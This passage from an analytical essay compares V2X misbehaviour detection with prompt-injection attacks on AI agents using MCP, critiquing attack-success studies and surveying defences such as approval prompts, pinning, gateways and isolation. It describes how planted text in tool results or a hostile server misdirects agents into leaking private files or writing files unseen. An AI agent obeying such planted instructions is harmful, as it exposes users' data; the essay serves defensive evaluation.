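The better planning method is therefore much worse during the years when only some cars have radios. In one of these runs, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles spent more than seven minutes on a trip that normally takes half a minute.

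These figures come from simulations of one intersection, with three simulated hours per setting and an attacker who never stopped. They probably overstate the effect on a real city, where someone would investigate a traffic jam that lasted for hours. But the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the signatures, so better signatures wouldn't change the figures.

Chen and colleagues point out that the controller's only information about the attacker's car came from the attacker. A careful attacker can send false messages that describe a normal drive. They suggest comparing the messages with data from sensors that the city controls, such as vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues pursue this idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, using roadside sensors and rules that normal traffic obeys.

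Open coordination always carries the risk of lies, because any participant can report a false position under any rules. The lie's effect on the intersection depended mostly on the controller's design. Its developers let one unconfirmed report change the lights for a hundred cars, and they could have limited that influence without excluding anybody.

### Checking a message against physics

Cars can detect some false messages without roadside sensors. A plausibility check compares a message with physical limits and with data the receiver already has. Suppose a car sends two messages under the same certificate, a tenth of a second apart, giving positions 50 metres apart. The car would have to be travelling at 1,800 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A consistency check compares reports from several senders, for example to find out whether other cars also detect a reported vehicle.

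For a long time, researchers tested such checks on private simulations that nobody else could reproduce. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provides a common dataset of 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg. It covers five kinds of false position, three traffic levels and three shares of attackers, with five runs of each combination. Depending on the kind, an attacker always reports the same place, reports a random place anywhere in the area, reports a random place within a few hundred metres of the car, shifts its true position by a fixed distance, or drives normally and then pretends to have stopped.

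The researchers tried four simple plausibility checks. One rejected positions too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver. Another compared the reported speed with the distance between successive positions. A third flagged cars that hardly moved, and the fourth flagged unknown cars that suddenly appeared nearby.

No check worked against every attack. The radio-range check easily caught random positions across the whole area but was less effective against false positions close to the car. The speed check did well against random nearby positions because they made the car seem to jump about. The check for cars that hardly moved caught attackers who pretended to have stopped, at least in dense traffic, but never those who reported random positions. The check for sudden appearances performed poorly in almost all cases.

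Shifting the reported position by a fixed amount was the hardest falsification to detect. If a car always reports a point about 290 metres from where it is, its reported speed still matches its reported movement. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, only about 30% of the messages flagged by the movement check came from attackers, no better than picking messages at random. The speed check did about as badly. The easiest falsifications to detect resembled a broken satellite receiver, but a deliberate attacker would choose false data that stays consistent.

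The checks also flagged cars that were sending accurate messages. The speed check flagged cars braking for traffic lights because their speed had changed since the last message. The simulated cars sent only one message a second. Real cars send basic safety messages ten times a second, so their speed changes less between messages and the check might do better on the road.

Later versions of the dataset contain more kinds of misbehaviour. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) uses 19 kinds, with 30% of the vehicles misbehaving in each simulation. That share suits training a detector, but it is surely far higher than on a real road. Where attackers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is false, and a detector catches 90% of false messages but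 wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 correctly and about 3,000 wrongly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) also uses VeReMi and includes attackers who send correct values too late. The positions in these messages were true when the car measured them, so they pass a check of whether they are possible, but the receiver may brake for a car that has already passed.

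Detection rates don't show how much harm the undetected messages cause. VeReMi consists of recorded messages, so the simulated cars can't react to a warning or to a detector's decision. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that F2MD, a widely used framework for simulating V2X attacks, also evaluates detection and reporting, not how vehicles move. Harm can vary widely between messages. In the traffic-light study, a single well-timed false report caused more delay than hundreds of others would have.

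### Objects that other cars report

Some developers want cars to use collaborative perception, which means sharing sensor data so that one car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind another car. The cars can exchange raw measurements from lidar (a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light), partly processed data called feature maps, or a list of detected objects and their positions.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examined how one dishonest participant might make a nonexistent object appear at a chosen place or make a real one disappear. As in the traffic-light study, the attacker controlled a legitimate car and could not break encryption or forge a signature. Signatures don't prevent this attack because the attacker changes the data before the car signs it.

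The researchers ran 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five cars in each. They also built a defence in which each car shares a map marking the areas around it as free, occupied or unknown. If one car reports an object where an honest car sees empty road, the conflict reveals the false data.

| Shared data | Goal | Attack succeeded | Defence detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar | Add an object | 86.0% | 83.8% |
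| Raw lidar | Remove an object | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Feature maps | Add an object | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Feature maps | Remove an object | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Object list | Add an object | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Object list | Remove an object | 0.3% | Not tested |

When cars share object lists, an attacker can easily add a fake car but can almost never remove a real one, because any honest car that sees it will report it. Sharing raw lidar or feature maps helps cars detect objects more accurately, but it also lets one participant's data interfere with everyone else's. The harm an attacker can do therefore depends partly on the format the designers choose.

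The table uses a generous definition of success, counting an added object if the victim's car detected anything that overlapped the chosen place. But the researchers also recorded data from three real cars at a test track and fed it to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In one replay, the software stopped the car to give way to a vehicle that did not exist. In another, it failed to detect a real vehicle in time and reported a collision. Because these cars acted on the data themselves, the SCMS risk assessment's assumption that false messages would only produce false warnings no longer held.

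Zhang and colleagues' summary gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but the rates for their individual attacks are 81% to 84%. Many attacks would go undetected at either rate. The defence also needs at least one honest car that can see the place being checked. In the simulations, honest cars covered 99.9% of the area within ten metres of the victim, but fewer would be nearby on an empty country road at night. A second attacker reduced the detection rate by 5% on average. A Sybil attacker might have a similar effect with one car by posing as several, so a check that relies on reports from several cars needs a way to confirm that they are separate vehicles.

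*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that uses a planned sequence of false data to provoke unsafe driving. The attack shifts the apparent positions of objects in real time and evades anomaly detection. The paper also proposes a defence that checks individual objects and detects small local changes better than earlier defences.

### How far V2X has spread

Very few of these attacks could cause trouble on American roads in 2026, because V2X is still used in only a limited number of places. The Department of Transportation proposed in January 2017 to require V2X radios in all new light vehicles, but never adopted the rule. In 2021, the Federal Communications Commission reduced the radio band reserved for transport safety. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later described deployment as "currently stalled".

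The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) is a nonbinding national plan to restart V2X deployment. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reports that the plan's goals for the end of 2028 include V2X on 20% of the national highway system and at 25% of the intersections with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* reports that the plan would double this coverage by 2031 and finish the national network by 2036.

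Progress so far is local. 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone* (2025) presents part of downtown Atlanta as the country's first "Day One Deployment District" and cites an estimate of $6.5 billion for nationwide deployment. 5GAA is an industry association that promotes the technology, so the word "milestone" deserves some caution. *V2X & Connected Transportation*, from the industry group ITS America, still lists regulatory barriers among the group's priorities for 2026.

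Volkswagen made V2X radio standard equipment in Europe with the eighth-generation Golf, launched in 2019, and in 2024 the Chinese government chose 20 cities or groups of cities for pilot projects that connect vehicles to roadside equipment. We can't tell from either fact what share of cars has a working radio today. Europe and China also have their own credential standards, which *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) compares with the American one. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes a European system with much the same parts as the SCMS: a root authority, an enrolment authority and short-term certificates for use on the road.

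Slow adoption gives engineers time to correct designs before many people depend on them, but it also prolongs the period in which the traffic-light controller must estimate the positions of most cars. Chen and colleagues cite an official estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after a mandate for 95% of vehicles to have radios, and the United States has no mandate.

### Fewer physical limits on text

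A signature doesn't make a software agent's statement true either. The skills claimed on A2A's Agent Cards, for example, are unverified. Agents also have fewer ways to detect a lie than cars do. A car can't be in two places at once or travel at 1,800 km/h, so a dishonest driver has to invent positions that obey these limits, ten times a second, within range of other cars' sensors. Statements about a contract have no comparable physical limits, so an agent that invents a legal opinion only has to make it sound reasonable, which language models do very well.

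Some statements from agents are still easy to check. A program can confirm that a clause quoted in a review appears in the contract, that the items on an invoice add up to the total, or that an airline's timetable lists the flight an agent claims to have found. The timetable, like the detector under the stop line, is a source that the party making the claim doesn't control. But these checks have the same weakness as the ones in VeReMi. A review that quotes every clause correctly but leaves out the dangerous one can pass, just as a car can pass by shifting all its reported positions by the same distance.

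Asking several agents for the same review could expose an omission if the agents are independent. V2X has authorities that approve each device before it joins and can later determine whether two certificates belong to the same car. A2A has no equivalent, so one operator can publish twenty Agent Cards under different names and supply all the reviews. Even honest agents from different firms may use the same model and overlook the same clause.

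## How much the protocol itself adds: the measurements

Two research teams have compared attacks on agents that reached their tools through MCP with attacks on agents that reached equivalent tools without it, and they got opposite results. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 52.8% through MCP and 26.4% without it. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reported 62.59% through MCP and 73.5% without it.

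In both studies, the baseline was an agent with tools built into its own program, so the model's calls went straight to them. Neither team tested an agent with private connectors to many outside services, the setup a standard usually replaces.

### Twice as many successful attacks

Maloyan and Namiot used 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing prompt injection benchmarks, and wrote the other 137 to exploit features of MCP. They tested three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Four of the five test servers did ordinary jobs, such as reading files and sending Slack messages, and the fifth was hostile.

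In the baseline, the same models called the same tools directly, with the same planted text and prompts. The researchers also slowed the direct calls to match MCP, which takes about 12 to 24 milliseconds per message.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
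| One server's text misdirects another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's summary gives the increase as 23–41%, which doesn't match this table. The smallest difference is 16.6 percentage points, and the three relative increases are 53%, 83% and 211%. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), corrects the range to 16.6–41.6 percentage points. The old range still appears elsewhere, for example in the literature review of *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026).

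The original paper also gives a third range, 7–15 points, from a comparison with the published scores of older benchmarks. That comparison is much weaker, because the older scores came from different models and one of them measures safety instead of attack success.

Sampling, which lets a server request output from the user's model, has no equivalent in the baseline. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the danger with a malicious server that summarised code and added hidden requests to its prompts. In one coding assistant, the server made the model write a story that the user paid for but never saw, changed how the assistant answered later questions, and had it write a file without the user's knowledge. But Model Context Protocol has since deprecated sampling, so a comparison that includes it is less relevant to the protocol's future.

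Leaving out sampling attacks hardly changes the result. For the other three kinds of attack, Maloyan's thesis reports an average success rate of 53.7% through MCP and 26.4% with direct calls. These are the same results from the same three models, so the thesis doesn't independently confirm the original finding.

It is also unclear how MCP could have caused the difference. A model's only input is its context, so if the tools, prompts and planted text were the same, it should have followed the planted text about equally often in both conditions. Something else must have differed, perhaps how the host labelled tool results or the checks it ran before calling a tool. Maloyan and Namiot don't compare the two contexts or state what counted as a successful attack.

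The paper attributes the largest difference to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent with built-in tools normally also puts all tool results into one context. The 19.7% baseline shows that one tool's output could already misdirect another without MCP. The lack of boundaries explains why such attacks are possible, but not why they succeeded three times as often through the protocol.

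### Fewer successful attacks

Gasmi and colleagues ran 3,250 scenarios on seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. The baseline was function calling, in which a developer describes tools to the model through the model provider's interface and runs them in the agent's own program. The agents had finance and healthcare tools and used the default settings in both conditions.

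The attacks were also more varied. Some planted instructions for the model, as Maloyan and Namiot did. Others targeted the software around the model by sending malformed data in a tool call, overloading the system, intercepting its traffic or adding an unauthorised tool. Of the scenarios, 40% used a single attack, 30% combined techniques, and 30% chained several steps.

The researchers ran each scenario three times and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, judge the results without being told which design had produced them. Human experts checked 300 cases. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model applied the criteria much as the experts did, though it doesn't show that the criteria were right.

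MCP did better overall only because it did much better against attacks on the surrounding software, which succeeded 57% of the time through MCP and 87.98% of the time through function calling. Attacks on the model succeeded 68.28% of the time through MCP and 59% of the time through function calling, so MCP was worse against prompt injection in this study too.

### How the mix of attacks decides the winner

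The overall rates depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers include. Writing p for the share of attacks aimed at the model, Gasmi and colleagues' results give:

MCP = 68.28p + 57(1 − p)

function calling = 59p + 87.98(1 − p)

When p is one half, these formulas give 62.6% and 73.5%, almost exactly the published totals. The two designs tie when p is about 0.77. If more than 77% of the attacks had targeted the model, MCP would have appeared less secure in the same experiment.

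Maloyan and Namiot's attacks all work by giving the model misleading text, so p, the share of attacks that work this way, is 1. At that value, Gasmi and colleagues' figures put the attack success rate 9.28 points higher through MCP. Both studies therefore found that prompt injection succeeded more often through MCP, but by different amounts. A company's own value of p depends on its attackers, and neither study estimated it from real incidents.

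The studies also make different assumptions about the attacker's initial access. Gasmi and colleagues found that an attacker could add a tool to the function-calling agent by intercepting its traffic, but had to break into a server to do something similar through MCP. They count this as a strength of MCP. Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker already controls a server or the content it retrieves, so their attacker doesn't need to break in. Their assumption fits a user who installs strangers' servers, since an attacker can publish one, as the Postmark impostor did. Gasmi and colleagues' approach fits a company that runs all its own servers.

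Function calling is a slightly odd alternative to MCP because an MCP host still has to describe its tools to the model, and it often does so through function calling. In either design, someone who can intercept the traffic between the application and the model's provider may be able to tamper with the tools. Gasmi and colleagues found that some of MCP's weaknesses depended on the provider, which fits this explanation. The 87.98% figure may therefore reflect how they built the baseline as much as any general weakness of agents without MCP.

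Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. In one passage, single attacks succeed 56% of the time with function calling and 60% with MCP. In another, function calling has the higher rate, at 45.3% compared with 38.7% for MCP. The researchers don't explain the difference.

The results for chains are also puzzling. The researchers define a chain's success as the product of the success rates of its steps, each depending on the one before. Adding steps can never raise that product, yet the success rate for one group of function-calling agents rose from 35% with one step to 95% with five. Perhaps the longer chains used easier attacks, or the judge counted a chain as successful if any step worked. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, which is close to the reported 95%.

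No team appears to have repeated either comparison with models released in 2026. These attacks probably succeed less often against newer models, since several applications resisted old tool-poisoning tricks in the client tests by Huang and colleagues. But lower success rates in both conditions wouldn't show whether the difference between them had grown or shrunk. The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of design. In Gasmi and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a Claude 3.5 model and 65.56% of the time against Claude Haiku, a gap almost as large as the one between MCP and function calling.

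### From one server to five

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of servers connected to an agent, with the attacker controlling one each time. The attack success rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attack spread to the operations of other servers in 72.4% of cases.

It makes sense that the risk rises with the number of servers, because a hostile server can do more harm if the agent also has tools for reading private files and sending messages. How much each server adds is less certain, because five servers usually bring more tools and more text than one, and the researchers don't report keeping either constant. The one-server figure is also identical to their result for instructions in retrieved content. If they reused that result, part of the rise from one server to two comes from a change in the type of attack.

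The 78.3% figure is often repeated, usually with the wrong source. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), published in VentureBeat, credits it to Unit 42 and links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide by the security company Cycode that also credits Unit 42 but doesn't name a study. Kumar (2026) had given the same credit by May in *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which does mention that one of the five servers was compromised. Unit 42's article on sampling contains no success rates and no test with five servers. The figure and the set-up match Maloyan and Namiot's experiment exactly, so the figure almost certainly comes from their work. They cite Unit 42 in their description of sampling, which may have caused the confusion.

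The experiment shows only how often attacks worked once an attacker controlled a server. Dhamsania omits that condition and adds that five connected servers are normal for a team, so a reader could easily conclude that most such teams will suffer a successful attack.

### The chance that any server is compromised

To estimate the whole risk, one also needs the chance that an attacker controls a server in the first place. Suppose each server has an independent 2% chance of being compromised during a year. The chance that all of them stay safe is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each server, so the chance that at least one is compromised is:

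five servers: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

twenty servers: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2%

Multiplying the chance that at least one server is compromised by Maloyan and Namiot's attack success rates gives a rough chance of a successful attack. With one server, it is 2% × 47.8%, or about 1%. With five, it is 9.6% × 78.3%, or about 7.5%. Most of the increase comes from having more servers that could be compromised, and the rest from the higher success rate. The example only shows how the risks combine, because the 2% is invented and the success rates belong to old models.

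Compromises are not independent when servers share a weakness, such as a flaw in a common library, or when one company operates several of them. Suppose all twenty servers use a library with a 1% chance of a flaw that compromises them together, and each has a further 1% chance of being compromised on its own. Each server's total risk is still about 2%. The chance that at least one is compromised falls from 33.2% under independence to about 19%, but the chance that all twenty are compromised at once rises from practically zero to at least 1%. A company that looked only at the chance of at least one compromise would think the shared library had made it safer.

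An attacker who controls one server can also use it to reach others. This doesn't change the chance that at least one server is compromised, but it makes the consequences worse, and a company can't treat later compromises as independent of the first.

Figures from Pynt (2025), a security software vendor that examined 281 MCP servers, show another problem with the simple formula. Pynt put the risk of exploitation at 9% for one server, 36% for two and over 70% for five or more. Two servers with a 9% risk each would have a combined risk of about 17% if the risks were independent, and at most 18% if the servers never failed together. The 36% must therefore include dangers that arise only when servers are combined, such as when one reads strangers' text and another can run commands. If Pynt's estimate is sound, adding a harmless-looking server can make the existing ones more dangerous, which a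 formula that treats each server separately can't capture.

### Isolation and unfinished tasks

If attacks spread because every server's text reaches the same context, keeping the servers apart should stop many of these attacks. Maloyan and Namiot tested this on attacks in which one server's text misdirects another server's tools.

| Data flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
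| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation removed most of the attacks but stopped the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. If no data may pass between servers, an agent can't read a setting from a file with one server's tool and then use it to search a database with another's. The loss would be smaller for a user whose tasks rarely need two servers, so the 61.8% depends on the researchers' choice of tasks.

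The attack rates apply only to sessions under attack, while isolation affects every session. If 100 out of 100,000 tasks faced such an attack, strict isolation would, at these rates, prevent about 53 successful attacks and leave 32,400 more tasks unfinished. Asking for approval would prevent about 30 and leave 6,800 more unfinished. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how harmful an attack would be. A bank might accept that many unfinished tasks, but few people would accept them from an agent that plans their holidays.

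The result in the middle row also depends on users reading each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get used to clicking "Allow", which would move the success rate back towards 61.3%. They also told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, but this reduced the success rate only to 47.2%, probably because the model could ignore the instruction.

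The researchers describe user approval as the default setting for AttestMCP, their proposed extension to MCP, with 87.4% of tasks completed. Elsewhere, they credit AttestMCP with an attack success rate of 8.7%, which is the result for strict isolation. Combining the two figures would be misleading because no single setting in the isolation test achieved both.

Strangers can still offer servers under any of these settings, so the extra danger between servers comes partly from a design choice. Maloyan and Namiot accept that MCP's designers deliberately made tools easy to combine, but they object that the user never explicitly agrees to the risk.

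### One test run and two false-alarm rates

Every figure so far depends on how someone defined success. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much this definition can matter by auditing CASCADE, their own filter, which inspects text before it reaches an MCP host. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. They tested it on 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 harmless ones. The version without a language model allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred 3,424.

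To report a detection rate, a researcher has to decide whether a referral counts as catching an attack. The same run gives very different results under the two conventions:

| Measure | Referrals and blocks count | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise either the 94.77% or the 1.51%, and a careless buyer might combine them. Neither column shows that a person would have to review 68.5% of all the texts, which would make this version useless for most companies. When the researchers added a language model to review some of the doubtful cases, it changed 1,492 referrals to blocks. This raised the share of malicious texts blocked to 42.28% but left the first column unchanged.

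The same ambiguity affects comparisons between MCP and direct calls. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction and tries to send a private file, but the application stops to ask the user. A researcher who scores the model's decision would record a successful attack, while one who checks whether the file left the computer would record a failed one. If only the MCP application asks for approval, the first researcher will find no difference between it and the baseline program, and the second will find MCP safer.

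Test material can also reveal the correct answers. About two thirds of the texts in the CASCADE test were made by adding one of five fixed introductions to another text. Four of these introductions appeared only with malicious texts and one only with harmless texts. Checking only for the four malicious introductions would have caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms, better than a set of 93 hand-written patterns. On texts without introductions, with duplicates removed, CASCADE caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless texts, much worse than its overall results.

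These copies also make the sample look larger than it is. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced their 5,000 texts back to at most 1,286 independent ones. Gasmi and colleagues also produced many of their 3,250 scenarios by varying others, so the set carries less information than 3,250 unrelated attacks would. We should therefore expect wider margins of error, but this duplication can't explain why the two comparative studies reached opposite conclusions.

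CASCADE's decisions depended even on the order of the texts. Its main blocking rule worked only during the first 48 requests because its thresholds changed after a warm-up period, so some identical texts got different decisions later. The researchers found this only because they had recorded every decision, and they corrected claims from their earlier versions. Neither comparative study has had an audit this thorough.

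### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare an agent with built-in tools, one that reaches the same tools through private connectors, and one that reaches them through MCP. All three would have the same current models, permissions and tasks. Their applications would follow the same rules about approvals and filtering, and the attacker would control the same text in each.

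The researchers would also record the full context each time. If the contexts and model settings are identical, the choice of connection can't affect the model's output, so any persistent difference must come from the surrounding software. If MCP adds text or presents it differently, the researchers could change that one feature and measure its effect. They could also test the effect of the number of servers by comparing ten tools on one server with the same ten tools spread over five.

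A scoring program would check what happened, such as whether a file had left the computer. The results would list separately how often the model refused, the application blocked the action, the user had to decide, and the attack caused harm. They would also show how many ordinary tasks each agent completed. Publishing the rates for each kind of attack would let a company calculate an overall rate for the mix of attacks it expects to face.

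This design would isolate MCP's effect on an attack already under way, but it would leave out the newcomers who could reach an agent only because a standard exists. To include them, researchers would have to follow comparable organisations with and without MCP and count how often each connects to a malicious or compromised service.

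## Defences and what each costs in openness

Nobody has found a single defence that covers most known attacks on agents. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems and compares 12 published defences against the list. No defence covers more than 34% of it. The list counts rare and common attacks equally, so the best defence may stop more or less than 34% of real attacks, but operators clearly have to combine several defences. Some of these let an agent use strangers' servers, while others work mainly by keeping strangers out.

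### What the NSA recommends

The NSA's May 2026 guidance combines nine measures for MCP. The NSA says companies adopted the protocol faster than its security developed. It compares MCP to early web protocols, whose loose rules gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. It also warns against treating each weakness as a separate bug, because a wrong assumption in one program can cause harm in another that relies on it.

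Most of the recommendations are established security practice. Organisations should choose maintained servers, separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and check every input against a schema and an expected range. They should run tools in a sandbox with few permissions, sign messages, and treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on. The NSA also advises them to log every tool call, keep up with security fixes, and scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers.

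Nearly all of the defensive work falls to the people who build or install the software. According to the NSA, the standard leaves them to decide whether to link a session to an identity, how to renew or cancel access tokens, and what to log. Many applications also let a server gain new abilities after the user has approved it, without asking the user again.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data because the data then stays on the organisation's own computers, but this holds only if the server's code isn't malicious or a sandbox restrains it. The fake Postmark package sent users' emails to a stranger even though they had installed it themselves.

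### User approval

Asking the user before each risky tool call can stop any attack the user notices, and it doesn't exclude any servers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, which can read data on its own but asks before other tool calls.

However, Microsoft, in *Information-flow control*, warns that frequent requests make users less vigilant and take away the autonomy that makes agents useful.

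Applications can ask users for approval less often by skipping the prompt when a trusted server's annotations mark a tool as read-only. Annotations from an unknown server don't justify skipping the prompt, so a cautious application will interrupt users more often when they use such servers. More informative prompts would also help, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported in March 2026 that no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

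*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, in which a program learns to predict the user's answers. This reduces interruptions, but an attack that resembles the user's normal work might then proceed unnoticed.

Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve a piece of text instead of each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. The user can read the email once and endorse it, and the agent then completes all ten items. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the agent carries that out too without asking again.

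### Pinning the approved version

Pinning blocks a tool if its current description differs from the version the user approved. Invariant recommended this check after its WhatsApp demonstration. Users can also pin the code of a local server. Anyone who had pinned one of the first 15 versions of the Postmark package would have kept a harmless version.

With a remote server, the user can pin only what the server sends, so the operator can still change the code without changing the description. Pinned local code misses security fixes until somebody approves the update.

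Pinning still lets strangers offer servers, but every change needs another review. A company with 20 servers that each change once a month would have 240 reviews a year. If employees approve all the changes without reading them, pinning provides little protection.

### Registries and allowlists

A registry is a catalogue of servers. A public registry that accepts almost anyone helps users find servers but protects them poorly. OX showed this by placing a malicious test server in nine of eleven registries. A company can instead run its own registry and let its agents use only the servers listed there, and the NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service in this way. A newcomer then has to persuade each company separately to list its server, as the operator of a new service once had to persuade each team to write a connector, though the company now only has to review the server, not write code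 for it.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a strict form of this defence for Enclawed, a commercial agent product. A server publishes a small signed file that states how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using the server, the host checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key is on its own list of trusted keys, and that the key's owner may vouch for that level of sensitivity. An encrypted web connection wouldn't provide this assurance, because attackers can get valid certificates for websites they own.

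Enclawed also limits which tools an agent can use on an admitted server. Its Gmail connection, for example, permits tools that search messages and create drafts. The host refuses calls to any other tool before sending a request, so it would block an agent that followed a planted instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The agent can still misuse the permitted tools, and Metere acknowledges that the system doesn't inspect the content that passes through them.

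Google doesn't publish an Enclawed clearance file, so Enclawed supplies a signed extension that vouches for the Gmail connection. If even Google's server needs such an extension, a small, unknown operator's server has little chance of being admitted in the strict mode. A more permissive mode only warns users, so they can still use unknown servers but can easily ignore the check. The limit on tools excludes fewer servers, since a company could admit an unknown operator's server and enable only two of its tools.

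### Gateways

A gateway is a program that all of an organisation's tool calls pass through. It can check who is calling, whether that person may use the tool, and whether the access token names the right server. Because these checks happen in one place, the organisation doesn't have to rely on every application to make them.

The July 2026 version of MCP gave gateways more work by removing sessions. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) explains that a gateway can no longer check a client once and trust the rest of the session, so it has to inspect every request. Servers may also use handles, strings that identify stored work. A handle can appear in the model's context, where planted text might get the agent to reveal it. Kale therefore recommends checking that the caller is entitled to use the handle each time.

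Identity checks alone would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because every request came from the right user's agent and used permissions the user had granted. Catching that attack requires knowing what the agent has already read. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, built a gateway that marks each tool as handling high- or low-confidentiality data and keeps a record for the session. In a reconstruction of the GitHub case, the agent read a public bug report, and the gateway then blocked it from opening a private project.

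This rule would also block legitimate work, such as an agent reading a public bug report and then fixing the bug in private code. Blocking only the later public post, as Microsoft's system does, would allow more of that work. Ntousakis's gateway also depends on handwritten labels and on tools behaving as described, so it is better suited to servers a company has chosen than to servers run by strangers.

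### Signatures and attested skills

The NSA recommends adding a signature and an expiry time to MCP messages, so that nobody can alter a message or resend it later. As with V2X, a valid signature doesn't make the content true. It doesn't make signed software safe either.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool did its job but also kept confidential data from earlier calls. When it next sent a document to its permitted text-recognition service, it hid that data in the request. Someone with access to the service could then collect the data.

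Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits a tool to sending data to a list of permitted destinations, blocked a direct transfer to an unknown address but missed the hidden data in every trial. When the researchers generated 91 variants of the malicious tool, a list of this kind stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own computer but none of the 20 that used a permitted service.

Their proposed defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. The malicious code still runs, but it has no forbidden data to send. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, and calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. An organisation can use this method with a stranger's code, provided it has labelled its own data correctly. But the organisation has to run the code itself, so the method can't confine a server on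 the stranger's computer.

An attestation is a signed statement by another party about an agent. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separately signed statements about an agent's developer, code, operator and deployment. Each skill the agent advertises has its own credential, tied to that agent so that no other agent can use it. The proposal resembles the independent skill assessments that Lotfi and colleagues suggested for A2A. Zou, Guo and colleagues have not yet published performance tests.

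Attestation could make it easier for strangers to work together. In V2X, one approval lets a car exchange messages with all the others. Skill credentials could do the same if many clients trusted the same issuers. But if each company accepted only its own issuer, a newcomer would again need separate approval from every company.

### Keeping three abilities apart

Willison's lethal trifecta suggests limiting an agent to two of three abilities in any session: reading private data, reading untrusted text and sending data out. For example, an agent could read customers' bug reports and private code but have no way to publish anything.

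The rule is aimed at data theft, so a planted instruction could still make an agent delete files without sending anything out. Meta's "Rule of Two" is broader because its third ability covers changing things as well as communicating. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three abilities in one session should not act without supervision.

Both rules let users connect to any server, but not to every combination of servers at once. In Maloyan and Namiot's test, strict separation blocked about a third of the tasks that an unrestricted agent could complete.

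The host also needs information about which abilities each tool provides. These aren't always obvious, since even a link that an application displays can carry data to an outside website. MCP's annotations don't yet identify tools that read private data. In March 2026, the maintainers were considering five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one by employees of GitHub and OpenAI. To be safe, a host could treat any unlabelled tool as having all three abilities, but it would then have to supervise every session that used one.

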